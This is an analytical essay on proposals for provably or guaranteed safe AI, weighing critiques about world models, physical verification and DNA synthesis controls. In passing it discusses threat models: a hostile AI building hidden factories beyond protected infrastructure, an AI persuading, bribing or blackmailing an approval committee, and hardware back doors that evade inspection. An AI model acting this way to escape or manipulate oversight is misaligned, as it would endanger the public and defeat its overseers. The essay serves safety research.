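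By the criteria in Ammann's later essay, the climate is a doubtful candidate for this approach. Ammann writes that it works best in domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out in large numbers. Long-run climate averages are more predictable than the weather, but a treaty can depend on a handful of leaders. Ammann prefers to use the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and research processes.

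Ammann thinks the approach can't cover chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. On The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber would say only "not yet". He described a strategy of starting with infrastructure and software, then joining up the verified areas like spreading spots of oil until they cover more of the places where a rogue AI could do harm. No one yet knows whether world models can be joined this way. Ammann noted that a power plant interacts with people and systems outside its own model, and that engineers must treat those connections as a further source of uncertainty. Each new connection therefore weakens the combined guarantee, unless someone can model it too.

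### Necessary, or one method among several

In their paper's abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues present their approach as necessary and its main rivals as inadequate. They kept this claim when they revised the paper in May and July 2024. But they are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they recommend a portfolio of safety methods, acknowledge that there may be other routes to safe AI, and consider partial successes worthwhile.

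The case for necessity rests mainly on the limits of testing. Those limits are a good reason to want more than tests, but they don't establish that the addition must be a world model, a specification and a verifier. Ammann said on the podcast that a model-based approach is one way to go beyond testing and might not be the only one.

The strength of the claim that guaranteed safety is necessary also depends on how weak a guarantee can be and still count. If the warehouse simulator counts, the claim is that developers of dangerous AI should at least write down what must not happen, model the surroundings and estimate the risk. Few safety engineers would object to that, but it would not make a hostile AI safe to run. If only level 8 and above count, the claim is far more consequential, and defending it requires showing both that such guarantees are feasible for highly capable AI and that no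 other approach would be enough.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk had dismissed proofs about model weights, attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper and was offered co-authorship. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he complained of a similar mismatch. He said advocates spoke of closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but of current and near-future AI in general when discussing importance, though he granted that these were often different advocates. Ammann's essay claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, which one can accept while doubting that the approach is necessary.

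### "The world is too complex"

Critics of the framework often object that nobody can model the physical world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model has to be sound, meaning that whatever really happens is among the things it allows, but doesn't have to be complete. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If a machine becomes dangerous at 50, nobody needs to know whether the temperature will be 12 or 43.

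This answers the objection that a guarantee requires simulating every molecule. It works well where a reliable limit is easy to find, such as the maximum power a heater can draw. Elsewhere, soundness can be very restrictive. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes instantly. A pedestrian standing a metre from the lane can be in it within half a second. If a sound model allows every movement a pedestrian can physically make, it allows one to step out ten metres ahead of the car and stay there, in which case the car will hit them.

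Unless engineers assume that pedestrians rarely step out without looking, the verifier would have to forbid ordinary city driving. But that assumption makes the guarantee depend on a fact about human behaviour that no proof can establish. Ammann acknowledged the general problem on the podcast, using the example of a toxicity model. The model could classify every chemical as uncertain, so that nobody would be allowed to make any of them, a result she called unsatisfying.

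Her essay also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The engineers had trouble modelling how the soft rubber of the bat meets the ball, and found that a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough to beat most human players. This is fair evidence that a model can leave out detail and still produce useful behaviour. But the simplification has no certified limit on its error, as Ammann notes, and a robot that misjudges a ball only loses a point, so the example falls short of what a safety guarantee needs.

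Defenders of guaranteed safe AI also reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, so theirs should not be singled out. A company that relies on testing assumes that future use will resemble the tests. One that trains an AI to have good values assumes that the training worked and will hold in new situations. Ammann argues that guaranteed safe AI at least makes its assumptions explicit, so outsiders can examine them and object.

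That is an advantage. An inspector who reads "each command moves the robot at most one cell" may well ask about wet floors, while nobody can inspect a neural network's weights this way. However, the reply shows only that the alternatives have a weakness too, not that a particular world model's assumptions are true. Some methods also need fewer assumptions. A crash test uses a real car and a real wall, so it requires no theory of how steel crumples, though it covers only the crashes that someone stages.

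Explicit assumptions also give engineers something to monitor while the system runs. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring an excellent idea, but wrote that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The remark is fair if the guarantee promises that harm is impossible. But if a guarantee holds only on a dry floor, a moisture sensor is useful because it can detect when the guarantee no longer applies.

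## Can the physical world be modelled well enough for the strong claim?

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that, for the AI threats people fear most, nobody will soon have a world model good enough to support a strong guarantee. Omohundro replied at length in the comments. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* named Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques she knew of.

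Three of Dickson's objections concern the world model. He argued that proofs are about symbols, not the world, that the worst threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions such a model would need. He also doubted that anyone could match a proof to a particular machine, or that AI would help in time.

### Proofs about symbols

Dickson expected formal methods to give, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour in the world over short periods. He thought this limit might seem too obvious to mention to people who had worked in applied mathematics, but he raised it because he understood proponents to be promising a way around it in the near term.

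One of his examples was NASA's Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021 with software that engineers had formally verified. Dickson considers such work worthwhile because it makes bugs less likely to end a mission. But software faults explain only some of the failed missions to Mars, and correct code can still act on wrong information about its surroundings. In 2016 the European lander Schiaparelli rotated under its parachute faster than its designers had expected, and a sensor stuck at its maximum reading. The computer used that reading to calculate that the lander was already below ground, and released the parachute nearly four kilometres up. A proof that the program calculates height correctly from accurate readings would not have saved the lander.

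Dickson expected software in self-driving cars to check proofs in real time about an approximate model of the traffic. He thought this could help save thousands of lives a year, but he did not expect a proof that a car will never crash.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay from the same year, was more hopeful. It relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules which are meant to ensure that a car doesn't cause harm, though others may still crash into it. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

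*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* the reaction time. The car behind may accelerate at up to *a* before it reacts, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

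If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), with *ρ* = 1 second, and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the rule requires a gap of 78 metres. If spilt oil then reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 108 metres, so the approved one is 30 metres too short.

According to *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, one can prove that if every car obeys the rules, crashes happen only when sensors are wrong. A critic replied in the comments that even with accurate sensors, the road might be more slippery than the car's system estimates. The critic also complained that the rules ignore pedestrians, but this was mistaken because one rule deals with children in a school drop-off zone.

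Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities in 2026, and the public case for their safety rests on crash statistics, not on proofs that they won't crash. Dickson's forecast has held up so far. AI has made it much easier to prove things about software, as the zlib library shows, so the labour of verification is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. But a proof that a car won't crash also depends on physical facts, such as how slippery the road is, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply those facts.

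### Does physics supply the model?

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete symbolic rule set. Omohundro replied that physics does have one for everyday life. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together account for everything people ordinarily experience. Experiments have confirmed this combined theory up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10. Some cosmic rays carry far more energy than that, but Omohundro thought an adversary would find such particles extremely difficult to produce.

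Omohundro's answer was that engineering disciplines use layers of models, each based on the one below. A gearbox designer therefore doesn't need to start from particle physics. Chip designers, for example, work with digital logic, which is based on a physical layout, which is based on the physics of electric fields and solid materials. He expected AI to translate these models into Lean, so that people could prove properties of designs at every level.

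A critic disputed how well the levels connect. The critic argued that engineers who model an optical fibre make different simplifications from those who estimate friction, and that they often take their figures from measurements instead of deriving them from the level below. They also overbuild, to damp effects they have no good model for. The critic added that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure.

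Another commenter, who had worked on simulations of molecules, agreed with Omohundro about the physics and argued that, with unlimited computing power, one could correctly calculate the freezing point of water from the known laws. Real computers are nowhere near this. The commenter's quick search suggested that supercomputers could calculate the behaviour of about two protons or neutrons directly from the theory of quarks, while a single oxygen nucleus has 16. The commenter probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

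I think both sides can be right, because having the correct laws and having a usable model are different things.

Suppose an engineer's model differs from the more detailed model beneath it by at most *e*₁, that model differs from the next by at most *e*₂, and so on down to the real device. The engineer's prediction is then off by at most *e*₁ + *e*₂ + …. This sum supports a guarantee only if every term is a reliable limit, but many come from measurements under ordinary conditions.

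An attacker will look for conditions in which one of those terms is larger. Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip, works this way, because the digital model treats neighbouring cells as independent when they actually affect each other electrically. Omohundro noted that the problem had grown worse as manufacturers packed cells more densely. He proposed modelling the electrical effect formally, identifying every access pattern that triggers it, and having AI rewrite programs to avoid those patterns. This might well close the gap between the digital and electrical levels, but somebody would have to discover the gap first.

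Omohundro also acknowledged that physicists rely on assumptions they cannot yet derive, such as molecular chaos, the idea that the velocities of particles about to collide are unrelated. He suggested adding such assumptions as axioms, as cryptographers do when they assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. He called this risky, since a powerful AI might control matter precisely enough to violate the assumption, though he thought that unlikely.

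He compared these assumptions to conjectures that mathematicians believe without proof. The comparison is limited because mathematicians may eventually prove a conjecture, whereas it takes experiments to test whether a particular piece of matter behaves as a model assumes.

### A bridge that follows the rules

Omohundro's best everyday evidence was bridges. The world has about five million, and many have stood for centuries, which hardly fits Dickson's claim of "rough approximations" over short periods. Engineers have precise rules for building bridges and know where those rules apply. Omohundro proposed encoding the rules in Lean, so that an AI could submit a bridge design with a proof certificate showing that the design follows them.

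A critic replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever they leave out. Honest designers have run into such gaps too. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind far weaker than the steady wind it was designed to withstand. Its designers had not allowed for the way the wind and the deck's motion can reinforce each other.

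Omohundro largely accepted the point. He had meant to show that formal methods could at least match current practice, while also making it certain that designers had followed the rules. He agreed that current practice would probably not be enough against powerful adversaries. Engineers would have to specify an adversary class, meaning the set of attackers and actions that a proof covers, and then rule out every harmful action in it. He suggested using branch and bound, which divides the possible actions into regions, calculates a worst case for each, and splits any region it cannot yet show to be safe.

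Suppose an attacker can park a lorry weighing 400 kilonewtons (about 41 tonnes) anywhere on a 20-metre bridge supported at each end. The deck can withstand a bending moment of 2,600 kilonewton-metres. If the lorry's weight acts at a single point *x* metres from one end, the largest moment is 400*x*(20 − *x*)/20. For any position between *p* and *q*, the largest moment is therefore at most 400*q*(20 − *p*)/20.

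| Lorry's position (metres) | Upper limit on the moment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 4,000 | Split |
| 0 to 5 | 2,000 | Safe |
| 5 to 10 | 3,000 | Split |
| 5 to 7.5 | 2,250 | Safe |
| 7.5 to 10 | 2,500 | Safe |

The other half of the bridge is a mirror image, so a few calculations cover infinitely many positions, which no number of test drives could do. But the result applies only to one lorry of known weight on a deck of known strength. It doesn't cover two lorries, or a ship that hits a pier, until someone adds them to the adversary class.

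### A ship without power

In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed and six people died. Omohundro presented the disaster as a case for better guarantees. He asked why the backup generator had not powered the propulsion, why no anchor dropped automatically and why no tugboats had guided the ship out.

A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The calculation is impossible using basic physics and trivial using a circuit diagram, where power sources are assumed never to fail. The commenter saw no obviously correct level of detail between these extremes. At most, engineers could prove that a modelled power supply withstands a list of modelled threats, and it wasn't clear that this would be better than ordinary engineering with a bigger safety budget.

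Omohundro answered that in general "we can't prevent physical failures," but that engineers could bound their probability, limit the damage and make it harder for attackers to cause or exploit them. This is a sensible aim, but it is much weaker than making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

The later investigation illustrates the commenter's point. In November 2025 the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the initial blackout to a loose wire, a fault that a circuit diagram would not have shown. A label had kept the wire from going fully into its terminal.

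One reader also broke a safe voyage into steps: engineers design a safe ship, managers approve it without removing essential safety features, shipwrights build it as specified, operators follow the manuals, and nothing unforeseen happens in the ship's lifetime. A proof about the design helps mainly with the engineers' step, and every step has to succeed for some 60,000 ships. A fleet of that size will average no more than one such disaster a century only if the yearly risk per ship is below about one in six million.

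Omohundro agreed that this fairly described the present. He expected robots to take over much of the physical work, and every machine to have a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of that machine. Formal rules could then govern the machine from raw materials to maintenance. Such records would make it harder to skip an inspection or sell a defective part. But a digital twin of the *Dali* would have shown the loose wire only if a person, robot or sensor had found it.

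### Threats with no boundary

Ships and bridges are at least definite objects. Dickson thought the most worrying AI threats would be much harder to model, and gave misinformation as an example. A user may post a chatbot's answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer doesn't know whose minds to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

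A programmer who supports proof-carrying code raised a similar problem within software. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that attackers can't make it misbehave. But proving that a series of ordinary requests from the program will never trigger an unknown bug in some old database server elsewhere on the internet would require a description of every system it might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. People could in principle know everything about those servers, down to the last bit, but they have no prospect of knowing biological systems that completely.

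Omohundro's approach avoids part of this problem by protecting the possible targets of an attack. If the owners of a database server prove that no request can corrupt it, nobody needs to prove that every program in the world is harmless. He said he was focusing on making infrastructure, including software, cryptography, hardware and social mechanisms, safe against AI attacks. This works well for a server, because its owners can replace its code, but not for human bodies and minds, which nobody can redesign to a specification.

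The defence also has to cover everything an AI might use. Another commenter imagined a hostile AI building its own factories underground or off the planet, out of reach of the protected infrastructure. Omohundro called this "potentially huge". His designs for a lasting solution require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considered the period before that happens the most dangerous. He hoped that networks of sensors, with proofs that they report only specified activities, might let countries look for hidden AIs without spying on each other. He said he didn't yet understand the dynamics well.

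He wanted people to be extremely conservative about systems whose safety is unclear, and to place the burden of proof on whoever builds them. Applied strictly, that would rule out a great deal. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The critic also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if the answer was to restrict such AIs to tasks that people can verify.

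A probabilistic guarantee still needs a model. Martinez Suñe objected that the framework asks for a bound on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. Dickson replied that for the worst threats only a bound very close to zero would be of interest, and that proving even a 50 per cent bound would probably take almost as much modelling as proving near certainty. The second claim seems right for a new virus, because someone who doesn't know what it does in the body can't exclude a 100 per cent chance of harm. It is less convincing for machines, where one known limit, such as a heater's maximum power, may rule out most of the danger.

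### Where the model has to start

Even with perfect physical laws, predicting how a system will behave requires a description of its initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer those facts from data and allow cautiously for the remaining uncertainty. Dickson objected that the problem deserves more than a footnote, because gathering such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

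He pointed to a map of human brain tissue that scientists at Google and their colleagues completed in 2024. It covers one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain, and contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes, and at that rate a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. People had checked only a few hundred of the cells for errors, and one of the project's leaders thought a complete map unlikely within the next few decades. The map also shows preserved tissue, so it lacks the electrical and chemical activity that a simulation would have to start from.

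A commenter added that small errors in the starting conditions can grow until a forecast is useless, as they do for three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Omohundro replied that simulating a system step by step is only one way to prove something about it, and gave the example of a weight on a spring.

If the weight has mass *m* and the spring stiffness *k*, its displacement *x* obeys *mx*″ = −*kx*. Its total energy is *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is its velocity. *E* changes at the rate *v*(*mx*″ + *kx*), which is zero by the first equation, so *E* stays constant. Since ½*kx*² cannot exceed *E*, the displacement never exceeds √(2*E*/*k*). If the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the weight starts with at most 2 joules of energy, it will never move more than 20 centimetres from its resting point, whatever its exact starting position.

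This is a good answer to the claim that a guarantee always needs complete data, but it requires a quantity that stays within known limits and a boundary that holds. If a child pushes the weight, the added energy may carry it further. The commenter doubted that anything as neat exists for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still constrain it from outside. How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. Limiting a drone's speed and weight restricts how hard it can hit someone, but not how many people a pathogen it carries could infect.

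### Sorting the proposals by feasibility

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, given two months after Dickson's essay, Hatfield-Dodds separated proposals that critics and supporters often discuss together. He stressed that he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. Omohundro later replied to each of his points.

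| Proposal | Hatfield-Dodds's view | Omohundro's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prove properties of a model's weights | Intractable | Agrees for today's large language models, and would check their outputs with a gatekeeper |
| Prove safety relative to a world model | Moves the problem without solving it | Engineers can design systems to be simple enough to model |
| Use AI to build verified software | Useful, but no substitute for work on AI safety | AI that only solves formally stated problems needs no goals of its own |

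Weights are hard to verify because of how computers do arithmetic, as well as because there are so many of them. Treating a computer's numbers as real numbers makes verification easier, but Hatfield-Dodds warned that it would make the conclusions irrelevant. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A proof that relies on *x* + 1 always being larger than *x* would therefore be wrong about the real machine.

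Hatfield-Dodds said he would still need convincing that the world model matched reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. In a later comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he called it "risible" to claim that models could be both sound and precise enough to be useful. That is too strong as a general claim, because the calculation for the lorry on the bridge is both, given the strength of the deck. The claim is much more plausible for models of human minds.

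He was most favourable to verified software, but expected machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so its risks would still have to be dealt with. He also doubted that AI would stay a mere tool, because a user can turn it into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. Omohundro's gatekeeper could check each command before the robot obeys, but it would need a model of the robot's surroundings to judge whether the command is safe, which brings back the problem of the wet floor.

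### What is left of the strong claim

The objections defeat the promise that proofs can make it physically impossible for a highly capable AI to cause harm, if "harm" means anything that might hurt people. Omohundro was probably right that the laws of physics are known well enough for everyday purposes, but those laws alone don't describe particular machines, bodies or minds. In his answer about the *Dali*, he gives up certainty even for a ship's power supply. Promises that an AI will never mislead or manipulate anyone are weaker still, because they also lack a workable definition of the harm.

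Narrower promises can still be strong. If attackers can reach a system only through its digital inputs, engineers can describe everything the attackers could send, and a proof can cover all of it, however intelligent they are. For some physical devices, engineers can also prove a limit on a quantity, such as a load or a displacement, that holds against a stated class of attackers. Inspection and testing are still needed to check that the hardware confines attackers to the inputs and actions that the proofs assume.

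Dickson's argument concerns the near term, so it doesn't show that far more capable AI could never build the missing models. It also doesn't refute Omohundro's warning that a complex system without a safety proof is likely to have flaws that a powerful AI could exploit. If that warning is correct and nobody can produce the proofs, people have no safe way to run such an AI.

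## What could be proved about a DNA synthesis machine?

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA molecules to order from a sequence of As, Cs, Gs and Ts. Biologists use the molecules to study genes and develop vaccines, but a terrorist could try to make a virus from them. In the bioterrorism scenario Tegmark and Omohundro discussed, no such machine would operate without a proof of safety. Critics and supporters have argued over this example ever since, often with different proofs in mind. Someone who calls the machine "provably safe" may be making any of four claims.

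| Claim | Specification | World model | What a proof would cover | Harm left outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless output | Nothing the machine makes can harm people | Biology, and what people do with DNA | Every effect of every sequence the machine accepts | None, if the model is right |
| Bounded risk | For each accepted sequence, the risk of harm stays below a set limit | The same, with probabilities | The risk of each sequence, relative to the model | The permitted risk, which adds up over many sequences |
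| Blocked list | The machine refuses every sequence on a given list | How the machine turns orders into molecules | Every possible order, compared with the list | Anything dangerous that isn't on the list |
| Signed orders | The machine makes only sequences that an authorised body has signed, and erases its keys if someone tampers with it | The machine, its sensors, its attackers and the difficulty of forging a signature | Every order, and every kind of tampering in the model | Bad decisions by the authorised body, and stolen signing keys |

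To prove that a DNA synthesis machine's output is harmless, or that its risk is bounded, engineers need a theory of what DNA does to people. They need a theory of the machine and of whoever might attack it to prove that the machine won't make sequences on a blocked list or that it fills only signed orders.

### What would a new sequence do?

Dickson argued against the claims that depend on biology. A sequence can cause harm in several ways, for instance as the genome of a new virus or after someone inserts it into a human cell. Even for a virus alone, he wrote, the only way to predict its effects precisely is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years.

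He compared this with what researchers had managed by 2022. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell", which had two billion atoms and was much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body for one year would take about 26,000 of these 20-minute simulations per cell, or nearly a billion billion in total, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one and never affected each other.

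Many decisions about DNA don't need such a simulation. Biologists can recognise the smallpox genome as dangerous because they know what smallpox did to people. But to show that a new sequence is harmless, someone has to rule out every way it might hurt people. Dickson's figures are therefore a strong objection to a proof of harmlessness, but not to checking sequences against a list of known pathogens.

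The programmer who had raised the problem of unknown bugs in distant database servers made a similar point about logic. Proving that a piece of DNA poses no indirect threat means proving something about all its possible higher-order effects. The statement to prove is

*for every effect e of the sequence, e is not harmful*,

and nobody can write down the set of effects. For a blocked list, the statement is

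*for every sequence s on the list, the machine does not make s*,

and the list is a finite file. The programmer knew of no verification technique that could handle an open-ended set of effects.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also took the proposal to mean that machines must verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". As an example of what biologists don't know, he mentioned recently discovered RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, whose purpose nobody understands. AI may make this progress much faster, but the missing knowledge has to come from experiments as well as reasoning.

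### The bound in Example 4.7

Dalrymple and colleagues give a probabilistic version in Example 4.7 of their 2024 framework. They imagine an AI "bioengineering agent" that can verify whether a given sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model represents the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

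Without the requirement to accept useful sequences, a machine that rejected every order would pass. But that requirement can conflict with the requirement to reject harmful ones. Vaccine researchers work with genes from dangerous viruses, so a single sequence may have both a harmful and a beneficial use. Which use is more likely depends on who receives the DNA, and the world model in the example leaves that out because it describes only molecules.

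Allowing some risk doesn't remove the need for biology either. Let *h*(*s*) be the probability that sequence *s* leads to harm, and let δ be the highest probability allowed. The verifier must show that *h*(*s*) ≤ δ in every model that the evidence can't exclude. For a well-studied gene, the evidence may exclude every model in which *h*(*s*) > δ. For an unfamiliar sequence, at least one such model will often remain, and a cautious verifier would have to refuse the order, much like the toxicity model in Ammann's example.

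The limit also applies to each sequence separately, so the total risk grows with the number of orders. If laboratories order a million sequences a year and δ is one in a million, the guarantee allows an average of up to one harmful sequence a year. To keep the yearly risk below one in a thousand, δ would have to be one in a billion.

Dickson asked for bounds very close to zero, and considered even a bound of 1 per cent much less interesting than a guarantee. A bound of one in a billion would be extremely valuable, but nobody knows how to establish such a bound for an unfamiliar piece of DNA.

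### Checking orders against a list

Elsewhere in their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues mention "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". They count these among the easy early targets, which need no complex specification or world model. One commenter said Dickson was attacking a straw man, because the proposal was to check narrower questions than whether arbitrary DNA is safe. This criticism is only partly fair, since Example 4.7 does require a judgement about sequences in general.

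If the machine checks each order against a list of blocked sequences, the proof is about a program that compares strings of letters, so it can cover all 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 letters. The proof wouldn't show that the list includes every dangerous sequence.

Companies that sell DNA already screen orders in much this way, but without the proof. A customer sends a sequence, software compares it with a database of sequences of concern, and staff look into any match. Some laboratories make their own DNA on a benchtop machine, so the check has to happen inside the machine. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US screening framework said that manufacturers should build in this comparison as a required step before synthesis, "in a verifiable manner", and use databases that are updated regularly. The framework also encouraged screening for other sequences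 known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from regulated organisms. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that screening software can miss some dangerous sequences, although upgrades improved it.

American rules on screening have changed several times. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. An executive order of May 2025 then directed agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. More than a year later, researchers, security experts and former White House officials were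 still calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports.

The US government published a new policy on 5 November 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers' identities and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, until about October 2027, under the supervision of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It doesn't cover existing machines or researchers without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, wants Congress to cover everyone else, and says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a suitable law has already been drafted. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel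 initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Even the field's ambitious targets fall well short of proof. By 2030, the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

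They also want public policies to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through. This conflicts with Dalrymple and colleagues' hope that every party will be able to audit a system's specification. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could resolve the conflict. Tegmark and Omohundro list such proofs among the things a provable contract could check. A manufacturer might use one to show that a machine enforces the list a regulator has approved, without publishing the list.

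### Making only what someone has signed

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro agreed that AI could not yet tell whether a DNA sequence was harmful. He thought provable technology was needed at a "much simpler and lower level". He complained that in 2024 anyone could buy a synthesis machine for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what it made, whereas a committee must approve risky work in biohazard laboratories. He wanted at least that much control over the machines. He later said that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe.

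His alternative could work like this:

1. A researcher submits a sequence to an authorised body, such as a biosafety committee.
2. If the body approves the sequence, it signs it with a secret key.
3. A secure chip in the synthesis machine checks the signature.
4. The machine makes the DNA only if the signature is valid.
5. If sensors detect tampering, the chip erases keys that the machine needs in order to run.

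The chip would reject every sequence that lacked a signature, even if an AI submitted a billion ingenious ones, so the machine would not need to predict what DNA does. The proof would depend on a model of the hardware and on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature in a practical amount of time.

The people who sign must judge whether a sequence is dangerous. If they overlook a danger, the machine will make the sequence, as its proof allows. But when people fail to consider a dangerous sequence at all, requiring signatures is safer than using a blocked list, because the machine won't make anything the committee hasn't examined. With a blocked list, it would make whatever the compilers forgot to include.

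That safety comes with delays, because researchers constantly order new sequences. A busy committee would probably come to rely on screening software, and would then give valid signatures to sequences the software had wrongly approved. A hostile AI could also target the committee itself. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, which puts any small group that controls dangerous technology at risk.

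Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio is another way to check where a sequence comes from instead of predicting what it does. The proof of concept, described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, puts a watermark into AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. DNA providers could use it to identify designs from a particular AI tool. Unlike a committee's signature, the watermark doesn't mean anyone has approved the design.

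### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose engineers have proved that a machine built to a certain design makes only signed sequences. Dickson asked how a buyer could know that their machine matches the design. The wiring might differ, a part might be defective, or someone might have added a back door. To check, the buyer would need the detailed design and the time and skill to take the machine apart down to its smallest components. Giving people that access would create new security risks. Chatbot users can't even see the computer that the proof is supposed to describe.

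Dickson concluded that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that proof certificates would help parties with little trust in each other to cooperate, much as verification has made nuclear treaties possible. This comparison partly supports Dickson, because nuclear verification relies heavily on inspectors, seals and cameras.

Tamper-sensing hardware could reduce the need for inspections. The manufacturer might put a different secret key in each machine's chip and publish the matching public key. To check a machine, an inspector would send it a random number for the chip to sign. Sensors would monitor the machine for unusual temperatures, pressures, movements, radiation, and electric or magnetic fields. If they detected an intrusion, the chip would erase its key and could no longer sign. A valid signature would be good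 evidence that nobody had tampered with the machine since it left the factory, as long as the sensors worked. Because an attacker might falsify the output of one sensor, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest checking several against each other.

A correct answer would not show that the factory built the machine properly. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A chip built with this flaw could still answer every inspector correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting the manufacturing process, tracking the hardware afterwards, and designing it so that sensors can find dangerous flaws. They present such transparent designs as a research problem.

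Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of machines. If someone has altered 1 per cent of a large number of machines, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. However, an attacker may need only one altered machine, and if there is one among 10,000, the sample has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors couldn't simply open all 10,000, because opening a machine would erase its keys, and installing new ones would create another opportunity for tampering.

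Dickson is therefore right that a certificate is not enough, but his objection is less serious for a claim about signed orders than for a claim about everything the machine does. If a small chip checks the signatures, and nothing else in the machine can start a synthesis, inspectors can concentrate on that chip, its connections and the factory that makes it. The 2026 American policy already requires federally funded researchers to buy new machines from approved suppliers, so regulators could make these inspections a condition of approval.

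## What does a probabilistic guarantee promise?

A cautious verifier for DNA orders would refuse a sequence if any model that fits the evidence predicted too high a risk. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, has tried to turn this caution into a method for judging any action an AI might take. From the start, he sought probabilistic guarantees rather than certainty. He discussed them in a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, and set out a plan in a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

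### Keeping every plausible theory

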